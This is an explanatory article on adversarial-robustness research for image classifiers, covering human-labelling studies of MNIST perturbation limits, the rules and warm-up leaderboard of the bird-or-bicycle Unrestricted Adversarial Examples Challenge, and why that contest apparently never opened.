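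Jacobsen and colleagues made 100 such pictures and showed them to 40 people, mixed with unaltered digits. For 21 pictures, the most common answer was a new digit, and for 14 of these, at least 70% of the people agreed on it. For 74 pictures, people agreed that the digit had not changed. On 98 of 100 unaltered digits, everyone gave the correct answer, so careless labelling does not explain the result.

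A limit of 0.3 therefore preserves most digits but not all of them. A larger follow-up by much the same team, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that a slightly higher limit makes a big difference. One of them also edited 50 digits by hand:

| Limit | Automatic method changed the human label | Editing by hand changed it |
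|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

At 0.4, ink and background can come as close as 0.6 and 0.4, so little of the original digit need remain.

The team then checked how often several networks' predictions matched the new human label. On the 21 digits whose label had changed at 0.3, an MNIST network trained with the MIT method and ABS with rounding, the two models in the comparison with high accuracy under per-pixel limits, never matched it. An undefended network matched it on 33%, or about seven digits. But in the 2019 version of the study, the undefended network also scored 0%, so the comparison at this limit rests on very few pictures. At 0.4, the undefended network matched the human label on 51% of the changed digits and the MIT-style network on 16%.

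The leaderboard counts an answer as correct if it matches the original label, whatever the altered picture now looks like. If an attacker turns a 1 into a 7 within the allowed limit, this rule rewards a network that still answers "1" and penalizes one that answers "7", as people would.

A classifier that always agreed with people would therefore be marked wrong on every digit that an attacker can turn into another. If the 14 to 21 changed digits in Jacobsen and colleagues' sample of 100 are typical, that classifier's robust accuracy at 0.3 would be at most 79% to 86%. The challenge network's 88.00% is above that range, but the sample is too small to show that the network has exceeded the true maximum.

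Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of MNIST networks on PGD with different limits:

| Limit in training | Accuracy under PGD at 0.3 | Accuracy under PGD at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

The higher the limit in training, the less often the network agreed with people on the changed digits. Of the last two networks, the one trained at 0.4 would have scored a point higher at the challenge's limit, even though it agreed with people less. Robustness in the table also closely follows the training limit, since the network trained at 0.3 loses nearly all its accuracy at 0.4. Sharma and Chen had been unable to train a network above 0.3, but Tramèr and colleagues succeeded by using a weaker attack in the first round of training.

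A mathematical proof of robustness does not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network whose makers had proved that it gives the original label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it matched the original label 96% of the time but the human answer only 63%. On the 50 edited by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label, which is often wrong for these altered digits.

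Networks can learn this behaviour without losing accuracy on ordinary digits because MNIST digits are centred and upright, and almost none lie between two classes. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting the bright pixels. In MNIST the count is a fairly good sign of an 8 and remains one after changes of 0.4, but it is a poor guide to whether a person would see an 8. When they added small rotations and shifts to training, the networks' labels matched people's more often, though those trained with large limits still did worse than an undefended network.

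Both failures occur because pixel distance does not match what people see. A three-pixel shift changes some pixels by nearly 1.0 and leaves the digit the same, while a change of 0.3 turns some digits into different ones. No limit can therefore include the shift without also including many pictures that should get a new label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance without this problem is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because a computer could use such a distance to label any picture by comparing it with one example of each class.

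### The defenders' reply

In their original paper, Mądry and colleagues wrote that they focused on per-pixel limits and that broader measures of visual similarity were an important direction for future research. Engstrom and colleagues explain that pictures close enough in pixel distance look alike, but pictures can also look alike when they are far apart by that measure. A classifier that matches human perception should therefore give the same answer when pixel changes stay within a small limit, and should also handle rotations, specks and many other changes. Robustness within the limit is thus necessary for general robustness, but not sufficient. It is also easy to measure, since a script can check the limit, whereas people have to check that altered pictures still show the same digits.

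On this view, the attacks with specks, rotations and shifts show how narrow the claim was without contradicting it. Schott and colleagues wrote that the MIT defense "overfits" to the kind of limit it was trained on. Tramèr and Boneh call this somewhat unfair, because the network does exactly what its makers trained it to do, and some loss of robustness to other changes may be unavoidable.

Mądry and colleagues at MIT made one claim beyond the limit, reporting that their MNIST network also had "significant resistance" to changes limited by Euclidean distance, with quite good accuracy even at a distance of 4.5. In their tests, fooling the network on half of the digits took a distance of more than 5. But they had tested it with PGD, which the thresholding filters make unreliable, and Schott and colleagues fooled the network on half of the digits with a distance of 1.4.

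The reply is weaker against the human-labelling results, because it assumes that no change within the limit alters what people see. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3, that assumption is false for perhaps one digit in six, and a model that keeps its old answer for those digits is wrong. Jacobsen and colleagues still consider per-pixel robustness a useful benchmark, but want researchers to choose the limits more carefully. They add that one limit may not suit every picture, since some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others. Tramèr and colleagues are more pessimistic and suggest that robustness within such limits may never lead to robustness against arbitrary adversarial examples.

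The assumption looks safer for the CIFAR-10 challenge. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25 on the 255-point scale reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 photographs, but the challenge allows changes of at most 8.

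## What did the unrestricted challenge ask of defenders and attackers?

In the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge, defenders had to build a model that tells birds from bicycles and never confidently mistakes one for the other (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*). Attackers could submit any picture, with no perturbation limit, as long as people agreed on what it showed. The model could abstain by declining to give a label, but one wrong answer would defeat it.

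Five of the six organisers worked at Google Brain, and the sixth, Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI. Their paper proposed the contest, and they expected some details to change. On the project page, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, they asked for comments and said they planned to open the contest only after defenders had conclusively beaten a warm-up round of fixed attacks.

### The argument for unrestricted attacks

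Two months earlier, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had argued that most papers on defenses claimed to improve security but studied a game that no real attacker plays. They sorted attackers by how much freedom they have and looked for a realistic example of each kind:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
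| A given input, with changes nobody can notice | none found |
| A given input, with any changes that keep its content | a pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | a disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and guards |
| Any input with the required content | spam that still delivers its advertisement |
| Any input at all | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

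The MIT challenges come closest to the first row. Papers on such attacks often give the example of a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could knock the sign over. This always works and takes no knowledge of machine learning. A safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

An attacker may be able to succeed without altering any pictures, by submitting ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Adversarial training can make it easier, because it often lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Based on the MIT group's CIFAR-10 figures, an attacker would need to try about eight unaltered photographs on average to find one that the PGD-trained network gets wrong, compared with 21 for the ordinary network.

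Goodfellow, who worked on both papers, disagreed with the other authors about how much such errors matter. He considered the number of errors less important for security than whether attackers can find them easily and use them repeatedly.

Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the MIT group's MNIST defense, ignoring the limit but keeping the digits readable. When they changed only background pixels more than two steps from bright ink, accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which didn't use the network's weights, drew a line across the digit at a random angle. It took a median of six tries to cause a mistake.

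Brown and colleagues gave attackers the freedom described in the fourth row of the table, requiring that each image clearly show a bird or a bicycle. In the earlier paper, Gilmer and colleagues wanted security research to start from a real system under threat, but the new contest protected no real system. It was also entirely about the worst case, although Gilmer and colleagues thought that testing models on kinds of alteration held back from training would be more reliable, because worst-case searches had so often missed successful attacks.

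Olsson, one of the organisers, later separated these two motives in *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, a 2019 post on why adversarial examples matter. Telling birds from bicycles clearly belongs with the unsolved research problems. Still, Brown and colleagues had practical uses in mind for a model that makes no confident mistakes. Such a model would protect against accidents as well as attacks. For example, a home assistant that has low confidence in the name it heard can check with the user before sending a private message, whereas a confident mistake would send the message to the wrong person.

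### How few images a per-pixel limit covers

Brown and colleagues also estimated what share of all possible images a per-pixel limit covers. They used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and assumed images of 229 × 229 = 52,441 pixels, each with 256 possible values. That makes 256⁵²⁴⁴¹ possible images. They allowed the attacker to change each pixel by up to 16 and counted 32 possible values per pixel, so at most 32⁵²⁴⁴¹ images lie within the limit of any one test image. With 40,152 test images, the share of all images within the limit of at least one of them is at most

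40,152 × 32⁵²⁴⁴¹ / 256⁵²⁴⁴¹ = 40,152 / 8⁵²⁴⁴¹

The paper gives the result as about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁹⁴, but that is an arithmetic error. The base-10 logarithm of 8⁵²⁴⁴¹ is 52,441 × 0.90309, or about 47,358.9, and the logarithm of 40,152 is about 4.6. The difference is 47,354.3, so the share is about 1 in 10⁴⁷³⁵⁴.

Two simplifications also affect the figure. A change of up to 16 in either direction allows 33 values, not 32, which lowers the exponent to about 46,650. Colour images have three values per pixel, which roughly triples the exponent. The share is vanishingly small in every version.

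That is a weak argument for dropping the limit, though, since almost all possible images look like random noise, which the contest would have excluded. A better comparison would count only clear pictures of birds and bicycles. Nobody knows how to count those, but a per-pixel limit surely misses nearly all of them too, because two photographs of the same bird taken a step apart will usually differ by more than 16 at many pixels.

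### The bird-or-bicycle task

Without a perturbation limit, a submitted picture may have no original label, so people have to label every one. The organisers therefore needed a task where people would rarely disagree about the label, even for strange pictures.

The organisers had two other requirements for the task. Ordinary machine learning had to be able to reach perfect accuracy on unaltered pictures, so that any failures would come from the attacks. The task also had to be too hard for a program written by hand, which ruled out tasks like reversing a string of letters. The organisers could have required entrants to use machine learning instead, but they expected that the best entries would then barely meet whatever definition of machine learning they chose.

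The pictures came from OpenImages, a public collection of photographs. Zhang and colleagues, who trained a version of TRADES on these pictures, report that there are 30,000 of them, each 224 × 224 pixels. A colour picture of that size takes about 150,000 numbers to describe, compared with 784 for an MNIST digit.

The organisers discarded unclear pictures to make the task as easy as possible for defenders. Google Research's examples are a bird riding a bicycle, an aerial view of a park and random noise.

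At least three people would judge each picture an attacker submitted. They would say whether it contained a bird anywhere, including a toy or cartoon bird, and then answer the same question about bicycles. They could answer "definitely yes", "definitely no", or that they were unsure but leaned one way. "Definitely" also meant that they were confident nobody else would give the opposite answer. Anyone who ruled out one object but thought the other might be present would then mark the pixels of the largest bird or bicycle and answer questions about it.

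A picture counted as unambiguous only if it met all of these conditions:

- everyone answered "definitely yes" for one of the two and "definitely no" for the other;
- the largest bird or bicycle took up at least half of the picture;
- the edge of the picture did not cut any of it off;
- nothing in front of it hid any part of it;
- it was a real bird or bicycle, or a photorealistic rendering of one.

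Google Research told attackers that they could submit "absolutely any image of a bird or a bicycle", including photographs, 3D renderings, edited composites and the output of generative models. The actual conditions were much narrower and would have excluded a painted owl, a distant gull and a bicycle behind a lamp post. The size condition is also unclear for bicycles, because the instructions don't specify whether the space between the spokes counts.

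This procedure does avoid one problem with the MNIST leaderboard, where a model could lose credit for labeling an image as a 7 after an attacker had changed it from a 1 into a 7. In the unrestricted challenge, the correct answer depends on what people see in the submitted picture, regardless of its source.

### The rules of the planned contest

Unlike the MIT challenges, the new contest would accept models from anyone, at any time. It would have no closing date. A model had to meet several conditions to qualify.

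Defenders had to publish the trained model and the code for training and running it, so all attacks would be white-box. They had to write readable code in one of a few common tools, and a review board could reject a defense that was obfuscated or very hard to reproduce.

The model had to process at least one picture a minute on a P100, a graphics chip common in data centres at the time. This lenient limit let defenders use slow models, which are also harder to attack. Square Attack used 10,000 queries for each MNIST digit, and that many would take a week on one chip at the minimum speed.

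A defender's model had to withstand every adversarial example that attackers had already submitted. The defender could meet this condition by training on those images, since the organisers would publish them.

The model could abstain on any picture an attacker submitted, and defenders could use any method for deciding when it did. A model that always abstained would never be wrong, so the organisers also planned to test each model on a private set of ordinary bird and bicycle pictures. The paper gives the requirement as 80% accuracy on this set in one place and as perfect accuracy on 80% of it in another. The second version is stricter, because it seems to let the model abstain on the remaining fifth but not get any of those pictures wrong.

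The organisers would publish a qualifying model by the end of the following week. At first, attackers who broke it would earn recognition but no prize money. The 90-day period that counted towards the main prize began only when the model became a staked defense, which meant that whoever broke it would win money.

Defenders could get a stake for their model in two ways. Every few weeks, the review board would choose the most promising defenses and put up the money. It would prefer models that were easy to run and had passed peer review, and would exclude any that someone had already broken. Defenders whom the board passed over could put up the attacker's prize themselves, and would get the money back if nobody broke the model.

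A team of attackers could submit up to ten pictures a day, which mainly saved work for the people who had to check each one. Attackers had the model, so they could test as many pictures as they liked on their own computers and submit only the ones that fooled it. To enter without asking the board first, a team needed an email address linked to a paper on the preprint site arXiv.

At the end of each Friday, the organisers would publish that week's pictures and send them to the human judges. The model made a confident mistake if all the judges placed a picture in one class and the model placed it in the other. One such mistake broke the defense. Teams that broke it in the same week would share the prize.

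Defenders could appeal if they thought a picture was ambiguous, and the board would either ask more people or decide itself. Attackers could appeal a rejection only in exceptional cases, since they could usually submit a similar picture instead.

Half the prize pool would go to the first defense to survive 90 days after staking, or to several defenses if they had been staked together and all survived. The other half would fund the small prizes for attackers. The organisers had not yet decided the amounts, and considered smaller awards for defenses that survived less than 90 days. They and other researchers associated with the contest could enter but not win money.

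### An imagined submission

Suppose a university team submits a model and the private set holds 1,000 pictures. The model labels 850 correctly and abstains on the other 150, so it qualifies. The organisers publish it, the board stakes it, and the 90 days begin.

An attacker downloads the model and tests it on thousands of computer-rendered images of bicycles. On day 20, the model labels a bicycle seen from a low angle against the sky as a "bird", and the attacker submits the image. Two of the three judges accept it, but the third notices that a fence post hides part of the back wheel, so the image is invalid and the defense remains unbroken.

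The attacker deletes the post from the 3D scene, checks that the model still labels the new picture "bird", and submits it a week later. This time all three judges accept it. The defenders appeal, arguing that a dark speck in the sky could be a bird. The board asks several more people, who all answer "definitely no". The model counts as broken even though it handled the thousands of other bicycles correctly, and the attacker collects the small prize.

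The defenders can fix the model and enter again. The new version must label this bicycle correctly or abstain on it, and it needs a new stake and another 90 days.

If the original model had abstained on the bicycle, it would have stayed in the contest, however obvious the bicycle was to people. If it had reached day 90, the board would have reviewed every rejected picture again, including the one with the fence post, before paying the prize.

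### Could a model win by abstaining?

An early objection was that these rules encourage defenders to build a model that labels the private test pictures and abstains on everything else. But defenders don't know which pictures are in the private set. A team might learn something about them by submitting many models and comparing the results, so the organisers reserved the right to run further tests. They cite the case of a team from the Chinese company Baidu that was barred from an AI competition in 2015.

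The rules explicitly allowed a model to abstain because a picture looked tampered with, and a model that won by reliably detecting attacks would have been a real advance.

The qualifying test works well against memorisation. A model has to label most of a set of clean pictures it has never seen, so it must also label many similar pictures. An attacker can alter any of those, and the model must then either label the altered picture correctly or abstain.

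Recognising altered pictures may sound much easier than labelling them, but Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the two are closely linked. Suppose a model labels a clean picture x correctly and, for every picture within a distance of 8, either gives the right label or abstains. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never abstains and is right for every picture within a distance of 4:

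1. Run the model on the altered picture x′. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it abstains, search all pictures within 4 of x′ for one that the model does label, and use that label.

The search always finds a point, because x itself is within 4 of x′ and the model labels x. Any point the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from x, so its label must be right. The same argument works for any distance and any way of measuring it.

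This classifier would be impractical because the search would take far too long. But Tramèr argues that a lack of training data, rather than computing power, seems to hold back robust classifiers, so even an impractically slow one would be surprising. Of 14 published methods for detecting adversarial examples, 12 reported results that implied a classifier far better than any known.

The proof implies that if a contest model labels 80% of clean pictures correctly and never gives a wrong label when each pixel changes by at most 8, then there is a slow classifier with at least 80% robust accuracy at a limit of 4. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without extra data reached about 79% at that limit, though they had to distinguish ten classes instead of two. Defenders in the contest faced a much harder task, because attackers could also make far larger changes or start from a new picture.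 Being allowed to abstain therefore helped defenders somewhat, but did not make the contest easy to win.

There is a positive result for arbitrary pictures, but it needs a different set-up. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give a method that rarely labels an attacker's inputs wrongly and rarely abstains on ordinary ones. It must see the whole batch of test inputs, without their labels, before it decides which to reject. With n training examples and n test inputs, each of the two rates is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

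√((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

Here d measures how flexible the family of classifiers is, and the proof assumes that at least one classifier in the family is always right. For d = 10, a million examples of each kind and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 2%. That still allows about 20,000 wrong labels, while the contest allowed none.

The contest also required defenders to publish a finished model before the attacks began. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker who finds one input that such a model misclassifies can submit it repeatedly, so the model cannot have a low error rate on arbitrary inputs unless it makes no errors or is given the inputs first.

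A weaker form of the objection still has some force. The 80% requirement applied only to the clean set, and no rule limited how often a model could abstain elsewhere. A model could therefore learn to recognise photographs typical of OpenImages, label most of those, and abstain on clear pictures from any other source, such as night photographs or 3D renderings. It would still have to resist altered versions of the photographs it labelled, but it could abstain on most of the new pictures the contest was meant to attract. Anyone could have measured the abstention rate by running the published model on other photographs, but a high rate would not have disqualified it from the prize.

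## How many teams entered the unrestricted challenge, and did the contest ever open?

Only two outside teams appear on the challenge's leaderboard, and both entered a warm-up round in which nobody could submit an attack. There seems to be no public record that the contest itself ever opened.

The warm-up began on 13 September 2018, when Google Research announced the challenge. Defenders had to beat the warm-up's fixed attacks before the contest would open. Brown and colleagues wanted to test their infrastructure and be sure that somebody could solve the bird-or-bicycle task under known attacks before they invited new ones.

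### The fixed attacks

The organisers used the same three attacks against every model, released the code, and scored each model on pictures altered specifically to fool it. Defenders could run the code themselves and keep adjusting a model until it passed. The project page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists 1,000 pictures altered by SPSA, 1,000 rotated or shifted pictures, and 100 pictures from the Boundary Attack.

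**SPSA**, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, without using its weights. It moves every pixel up or down at random by a small amount c, then makes the opposite change, and compares the loss at the two points. If v is the list of random signs, one estimate is

ĝ = v · [L(x + c·v) − L(x − c·v)] / (2c)

For a picture with two pixels and the loss L = 3x₁ − x₂, the gradient is (3, −1). If both signs are positive, the fraction equals 2 and the estimate is (2, 2). If only the second sign is negative, the fraction equals 4 and the estimate is (4, −4). Each estimate is poor, but their average is exactly (3, −1). The attack averages many such estimates, takes a step, and brings the picture back within the per-pixel limit, as PGD does. Each estimate needs only two queries regardless of the picture's size, whereas testing each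 number separately would take at least 150,000 queries for a picture in this contest.

The spatial attack, which Engstrom and colleagues had used on the MIT-style networks, tries every combination of rotation and shift on a grid and keeps one that fools the model.

**The Boundary Attack** needs only the model's label. To attack a photograph of a bird, it starts from a different picture that the model labels "bicycle". It repeatedly makes a small random move sideways and a small step towards the bird, keeping the result only if the model still labels it "bicycle". After thousands of steps, the picture looks much like the original but is still just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The attack succeeds if the final Euclidean distance to the original is below a set limit. It is slow, which may be why the organisers used only 100 pictures.

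The organisers later added a fourth test, common corruptions, which usually means damage such as blur, noise or heavy compression. No attacker chooses the damage, so this test measures whether a model handles poor-quality photographs. An early copy of *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* has no column for it.

### The organisers' own sham defense

Brown and colleagues expected many "uninteresting defenses" that would beat these particular attacks without making a model more robust, and they wrote one to prove the point. It wraps an ordinary model in two lines of code. The first adds a little random noise to the picture, with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel. The second replaces the model's two scores with a 1 for the higher and a 0 for the lower.

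The all-or-nothing scores stop SPSA through a simple form of gradient masking. Suppose the original model gives a bird photograph a 90% chance of being a bird, and SPSA's two small changes would move this to 91% and 89%. The attack uses the difference to choose a direction. After the second line of code, both outputs are 1, so the difference and the estimated gradient are zero.

The noise stops the Boundary Attack, which has to follow the decision boundary closely, because fresh noise shifts that boundary slightly at every query. The attack may keep a step because one noise draw caused a misclassification, even though the model labels the same picture correctly on the next query.

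According to Brown and colleagues, the two lines stop both attacks completely. The adversarial examples all still exist, though, and anyone with the code could find them by removing the second line, averaging the gradient over many draws of noise, and running PGD as usual. Athalye and colleagues had broken published defenses in a similar way earlier that year. The planned contest gave attackers the code, so this defense would have been useless there.

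The trick doesn't help against the spatial attack, which tries every rotation and shift and checks the label. But one of Google Brain's ordinary networks scored 92.2% on that test without it. With the two extra lines, that network should have scored close to 100% on the other two attacks, and so placed near the top of the leaderboard without any training against attacks.

### The leaderboard

These are the four models listed for birds and bicycles:

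| Model | Submitted by | Date | Clean pictures | Common corruptions | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato | 14 December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRADESv2 | Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li | 17 January 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | Google Brain | 29 September 2018 | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
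| ResNet trained on the contest's extra pictures | Google Brain | 1 October 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |

The two Google Brain models were undefended baselines. Training on ImageNet's much larger and more varied collection made a network far better on rotated and damaged pictures, but hardly helped against SPSA or the Boundary Attack.

All the figures are accuracies at 80% coverage, so a model could in effect abstain on the fifth of the pictures it was least sure about. It is unclear from the project page whether the organisers removed that fifth from each attack's pictures or used clean pictures to set a confidence threshold. The scores of 4.0% and 8.0% in the Boundary column suggest a threshold, because they would be impossible if only 80 of the 100 pictures had counted. A score of 100% therefore probably means that the model made no confident mistakes, even if it labelled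 some pictures incorrectly.

On that reading, TRADESv2 made about five confident mistakes each on the spatial and Boundary pictures. Zhang was the first author of the TRADES paper, and Li worked at Lehigh University. TRADES normally trains against changes with a per-pixel limit, but the Boundary Attack has a Euclidean limit. This may explain why TRADESv2 was perfect against SPSA but not against the Boundary Attack. The leaderboard marks the entry as not open source, so Zhang and Li would have had to publish its code before entering it in the full contest.

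Qin and Uesato's perfect score also rests on a small sample. A model that made confident mistakes on 3% of Boundary pictures would still have about a 5% chance of making none on a sample of 100. The full contest allowed no mistakes on any picture an attacker could make.

The warm-up had a second, easier task with two kinds of MNIST digit. Its leaderboard lists only two networks, both from Google Brain. The undefended one scored 0% on all three attacks (SPSA, spatial and Boundary). The other, trained with the MIT group's method, scored 19.6% on SPSA and 0% on the other two. The early copy of the page has the two SPSA figures swapped, and the organisers presumably corrected them.

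### How many teams were there?

The page shows only the top few distinct models for each task, so it does not give a total. But the MNIST table includes even a network that failed every attack, which suggests that no outside team entered that task. The bird-or-bicycle table might leave out some weaker models.

Activity on the project's code repository also points to a low number. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / openphilanthropy / unrestricted-adversarial-examples issue stats* counts 34 pull requests (proposed code changes). Four accounts with collaborator status made 30 of them, and four other accounts made one each. Two of those four appear to belong to Qin and Li. If teams had to submit a pull request to get on the leaderboard, at most four outside accounts entered, but some teams may have used another route.

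More people showed interest in the contest than took part. The repository has 331 stars (bookmarks) and 54 forks (personal copies of the code), according to Good First Issue's *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*. Ecosyste.ms lists 52 questions and problem reports, 34 of them from accounts without collaborator status.

### Local linearization

The method behind the perfect score comes from Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, a paper from DeepMind. They wanted to make adversarial training cheaper. Each step of PGD during training costs another pass through the network. Using fewer steps saves time but can ruin the defense. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with different numbers of steps and tested them with MultiTargeted, the attack that tries each wrong label in turn:

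| PGD steps in training | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy under MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

When the training attack takes only one or two steps, the network learns to make its loss jagged around each training image. The gradient then points in useless directions, so the short attack fails, but a longer one still succeeds. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same collapse in their network trained on FGSM.

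Qin and colleagues measured how jagged the loss is by comparing it with a straight-line prediction from the gradient. For a change δ to picture x, the prediction is off by

g(δ; x) = | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇L(x) |

They write γ for the largest such error that a change within the perturbation limit can cause. In their CIFAR-10 networks, γ was around 10 after training with one or two steps of PGD, and around 0.1 after four or more.

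A small γ limits what an attacker can do. The true change in the loss is the predicted change plus the prediction error, so

| L(x + δ) − L(x) | ≤ | δ · ∇L(x) | + γ

For example, if a one-pixel picture has a loss of 0.2, a slope of 2 and a perturbation limit of 0.1, the straight-line estimate of the rise in loss is at most 0.2. If that estimate is never off by more than 0.05, the loss cannot exceed 0.45 within the limit. The defender can lower this bound by making the slope gentler or the loss straighter.

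Local linearization does both. It trains the network to minimise

L(x) + λγ + μ | δ* · ∇L(x) |

where δ* is the change at which the straight line predicts worst, and λ and μ set the weights of the two penalties. Training still has to search for δ*, but a short search is enough. With two search steps, the method produced a CIFAR-10 network with 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 0% for ordinary adversarial training with two steps.

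The bound is a theorem, but it does not prove that a trained network is robust. Finding the true γ is a maximisation problem, like finding the worst attack. If the search misses the worst point, the calculated bound is too low.

The savings were largest on ImageNet. With changes of up to 4 on the 255-point scale, local linearization reached 47.0% accuracy under attack after seven hours of training on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips. Ordinary adversarial training, with 30 steps of PGD, took 36 hours and reached 39.7%. On CIFAR-10, at the MIT challenge's limit of 8, the gain was smaller:

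| Training method | Unaltered photographs | PGD with one changing target | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 55.3% | 49.8% |
| TRADES | 88.1% | 51.7% | 50.5% |
| Local linearization | 86.3% | 55.0% | 52.8% |

Switching to the stronger attack lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points for adversarial training and 2.1 for local linearization. Qin and colleagues take the smaller drop as a sign that weak attacks overestimate their network's robustness by less. Accuracy fell only 1.1 points for TRADES, although its loss function does not explicitly encourage local linearity.

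### From 53% to 100%

For the warm-up, Qin and Uesato started with an ImageNet network trained by local linearization. They then adversarially trained it on the contest's main and extra images, as they explain in *Unrestricted Adversarial Challenge*, the notes accompanying their code. Uesato was also first author of the paper from which the organisers took the SPSA attack, and Brown and colleagues thank Uesato for comments on their drafts.

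The same method left nearly half of the CIFAR-10 photographs open to attack but made no mistakes here, partly because the warm-up attacks were weaker. Unlike MultiTargeted, none of them use the network's weights. The model could also abstain on pictures where its confidence was low.

The choice of classes probably helped too. On CIFAR-10, an attacker can make a network mistake a truck for an automobile, and on ImageNet one breed of dog for another. In the warm-up, the only possible mistake was to confuse a bird with a bicycle, which look nothing alike. At a limit of 4, Qin and colleagues' ImageNet network kept only 47.0% accuracy when any wrong label would do. When the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label, chosen at random, the attack succeeded 0.4% of the time. At a limit of 16 it succeeded 43.8% of the time, so larger changes remove much of this protection. In the full contest,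 the attacker could have made changes of any size.

### What happened after the last entry

The project page still describes Qin and Uesato's entry as the latest submission. The organisers write there that the entry "has claimed to solve the warm-up", that they are verifying it with their advisory board, and that they are preparing to launch the full contest. The page still invites entries to the warm-up.

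The page does not give the result of the check. According to Good First Issue, the code last changed on 17 September 2020, two years and four days after the announcement and nine months after the DeepMind entry. Ecosyste.ms found no new questions, problem reports or proposed changes in the year before its count. The contest apparently never opened to attackers. No launch announcement, list of staked defenses or prize winner seems to exist, and neither does a notice of cancellation.

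At some point the repository moved to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, most likely through Olsson, one of the organisers, who later worked there. Open Philanthropy lists Olsson as the investigator for a $330,792 grant to Stanford University for research on adversarial robustness by Dimitris Tsipras, who co-wrote the paper behind the MIT challenges with Mądry. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy revived the contest.

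Other organisers, including some from Alibaba and Tsinghua University, took up part of the idea. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes their contest, in which attackers could make large, visible changes to pictures as long as people still saw the same thing. This gave attackers much more freedom than a per-pixel limit, but they still had to modify an existing picture rather than supply any image of a bird or bicycle they liked.

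### Why did so few teams enter, and why did the contest stall?

The organisers seem never to have explained publicly why turnout was low or why the contest didn't open, so the reasons here are inferences. The two need separate explanations, because one convincing model was enough to open the contest and the organisers had a candidate from December 2019.

Defenders stood to gain little from the warm-up. It had no prize money, and the organisers had themselves published a trick that beat two of the three attacks, so a perfect score would have impressed few reviewers. But a two-point gain on CIFAR-10 was enough for a paper, because other researchers had tested their own defenses on the same photographs with the same limit. Qin and colleagues based their paper on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results under per-pixel limits, and submitted their bird-or-bicycle entry months after it came out.

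The warm-up competed directly with the Adversarial Vision Challenge, a contest held for the 2018 NIPS conference that offered $15,000 in computing credits. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* (2018) lists a prize of $250 for each of the top 20 teams in each of three tracks as of 28 September, only 15 days after the bird-or-bicycle warm-up opened. The NIPS contest's defense track, which Zhang's team won, received about 2,000 submissions. Many of these were probably repeated attempts by the same teams, so the gap in participation is smaller than it looks. Still, $250 in credits is a modest prize, so the warm-up's lack of money can hardly be the only reason for its low turnout. A deadline and a place at a major conference may have mattered more.

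The full contest would have been less appealing to defenders. They would have lost the prize over a single confident mistake, and attackers could search for one on their own computers. If a model made such a mistake on only one in 100,000 clear pictures of birds and bicycles, an attacker who rendered 300,000 random ones would have a 95% chance of finding a mistake. A researcher who expected to lose within days had little reason to spend months preparing, even for the warm-up.

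None of this would have stopped the organisers from opening the contest. Their advisory board may have found a problem with the DeepMind entry, although the organisers left its scores on the leaderboard and could have asked for a corrected version.

Money may also have stopped the contest. Brown and colleagues advertised "a large prize pool" but never set an amount, and they warned that financial constraints would keep them from putting prize money behind every defense. They also had to pay people to label pictures. If 20 teams had each submitted the maximum of ten pictures a day for 90 days, three judgements per picture would have meant 54,000 judgements, or 900 hours of work at a minute each. That is a significant expense for a small research project but not for Google, so labelling costs alone probably did not stop the contest.

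A shortage of staff time seems a more likely obstacle. The contest had no closing date, and it would have needed people to publish attacks every week, hear appeals and check suspicious defenses. The project relied heavily on one person. An account that appears to be Brown's made 22 of the 34 pull requests that Ecosyste.ms counted, and nobody else made more than five. Olsson, who announced the challenge with Brown, later changed jobs. By the time the DeepMind entry arrived, 15 months after the launch, the organisers may have had other work.

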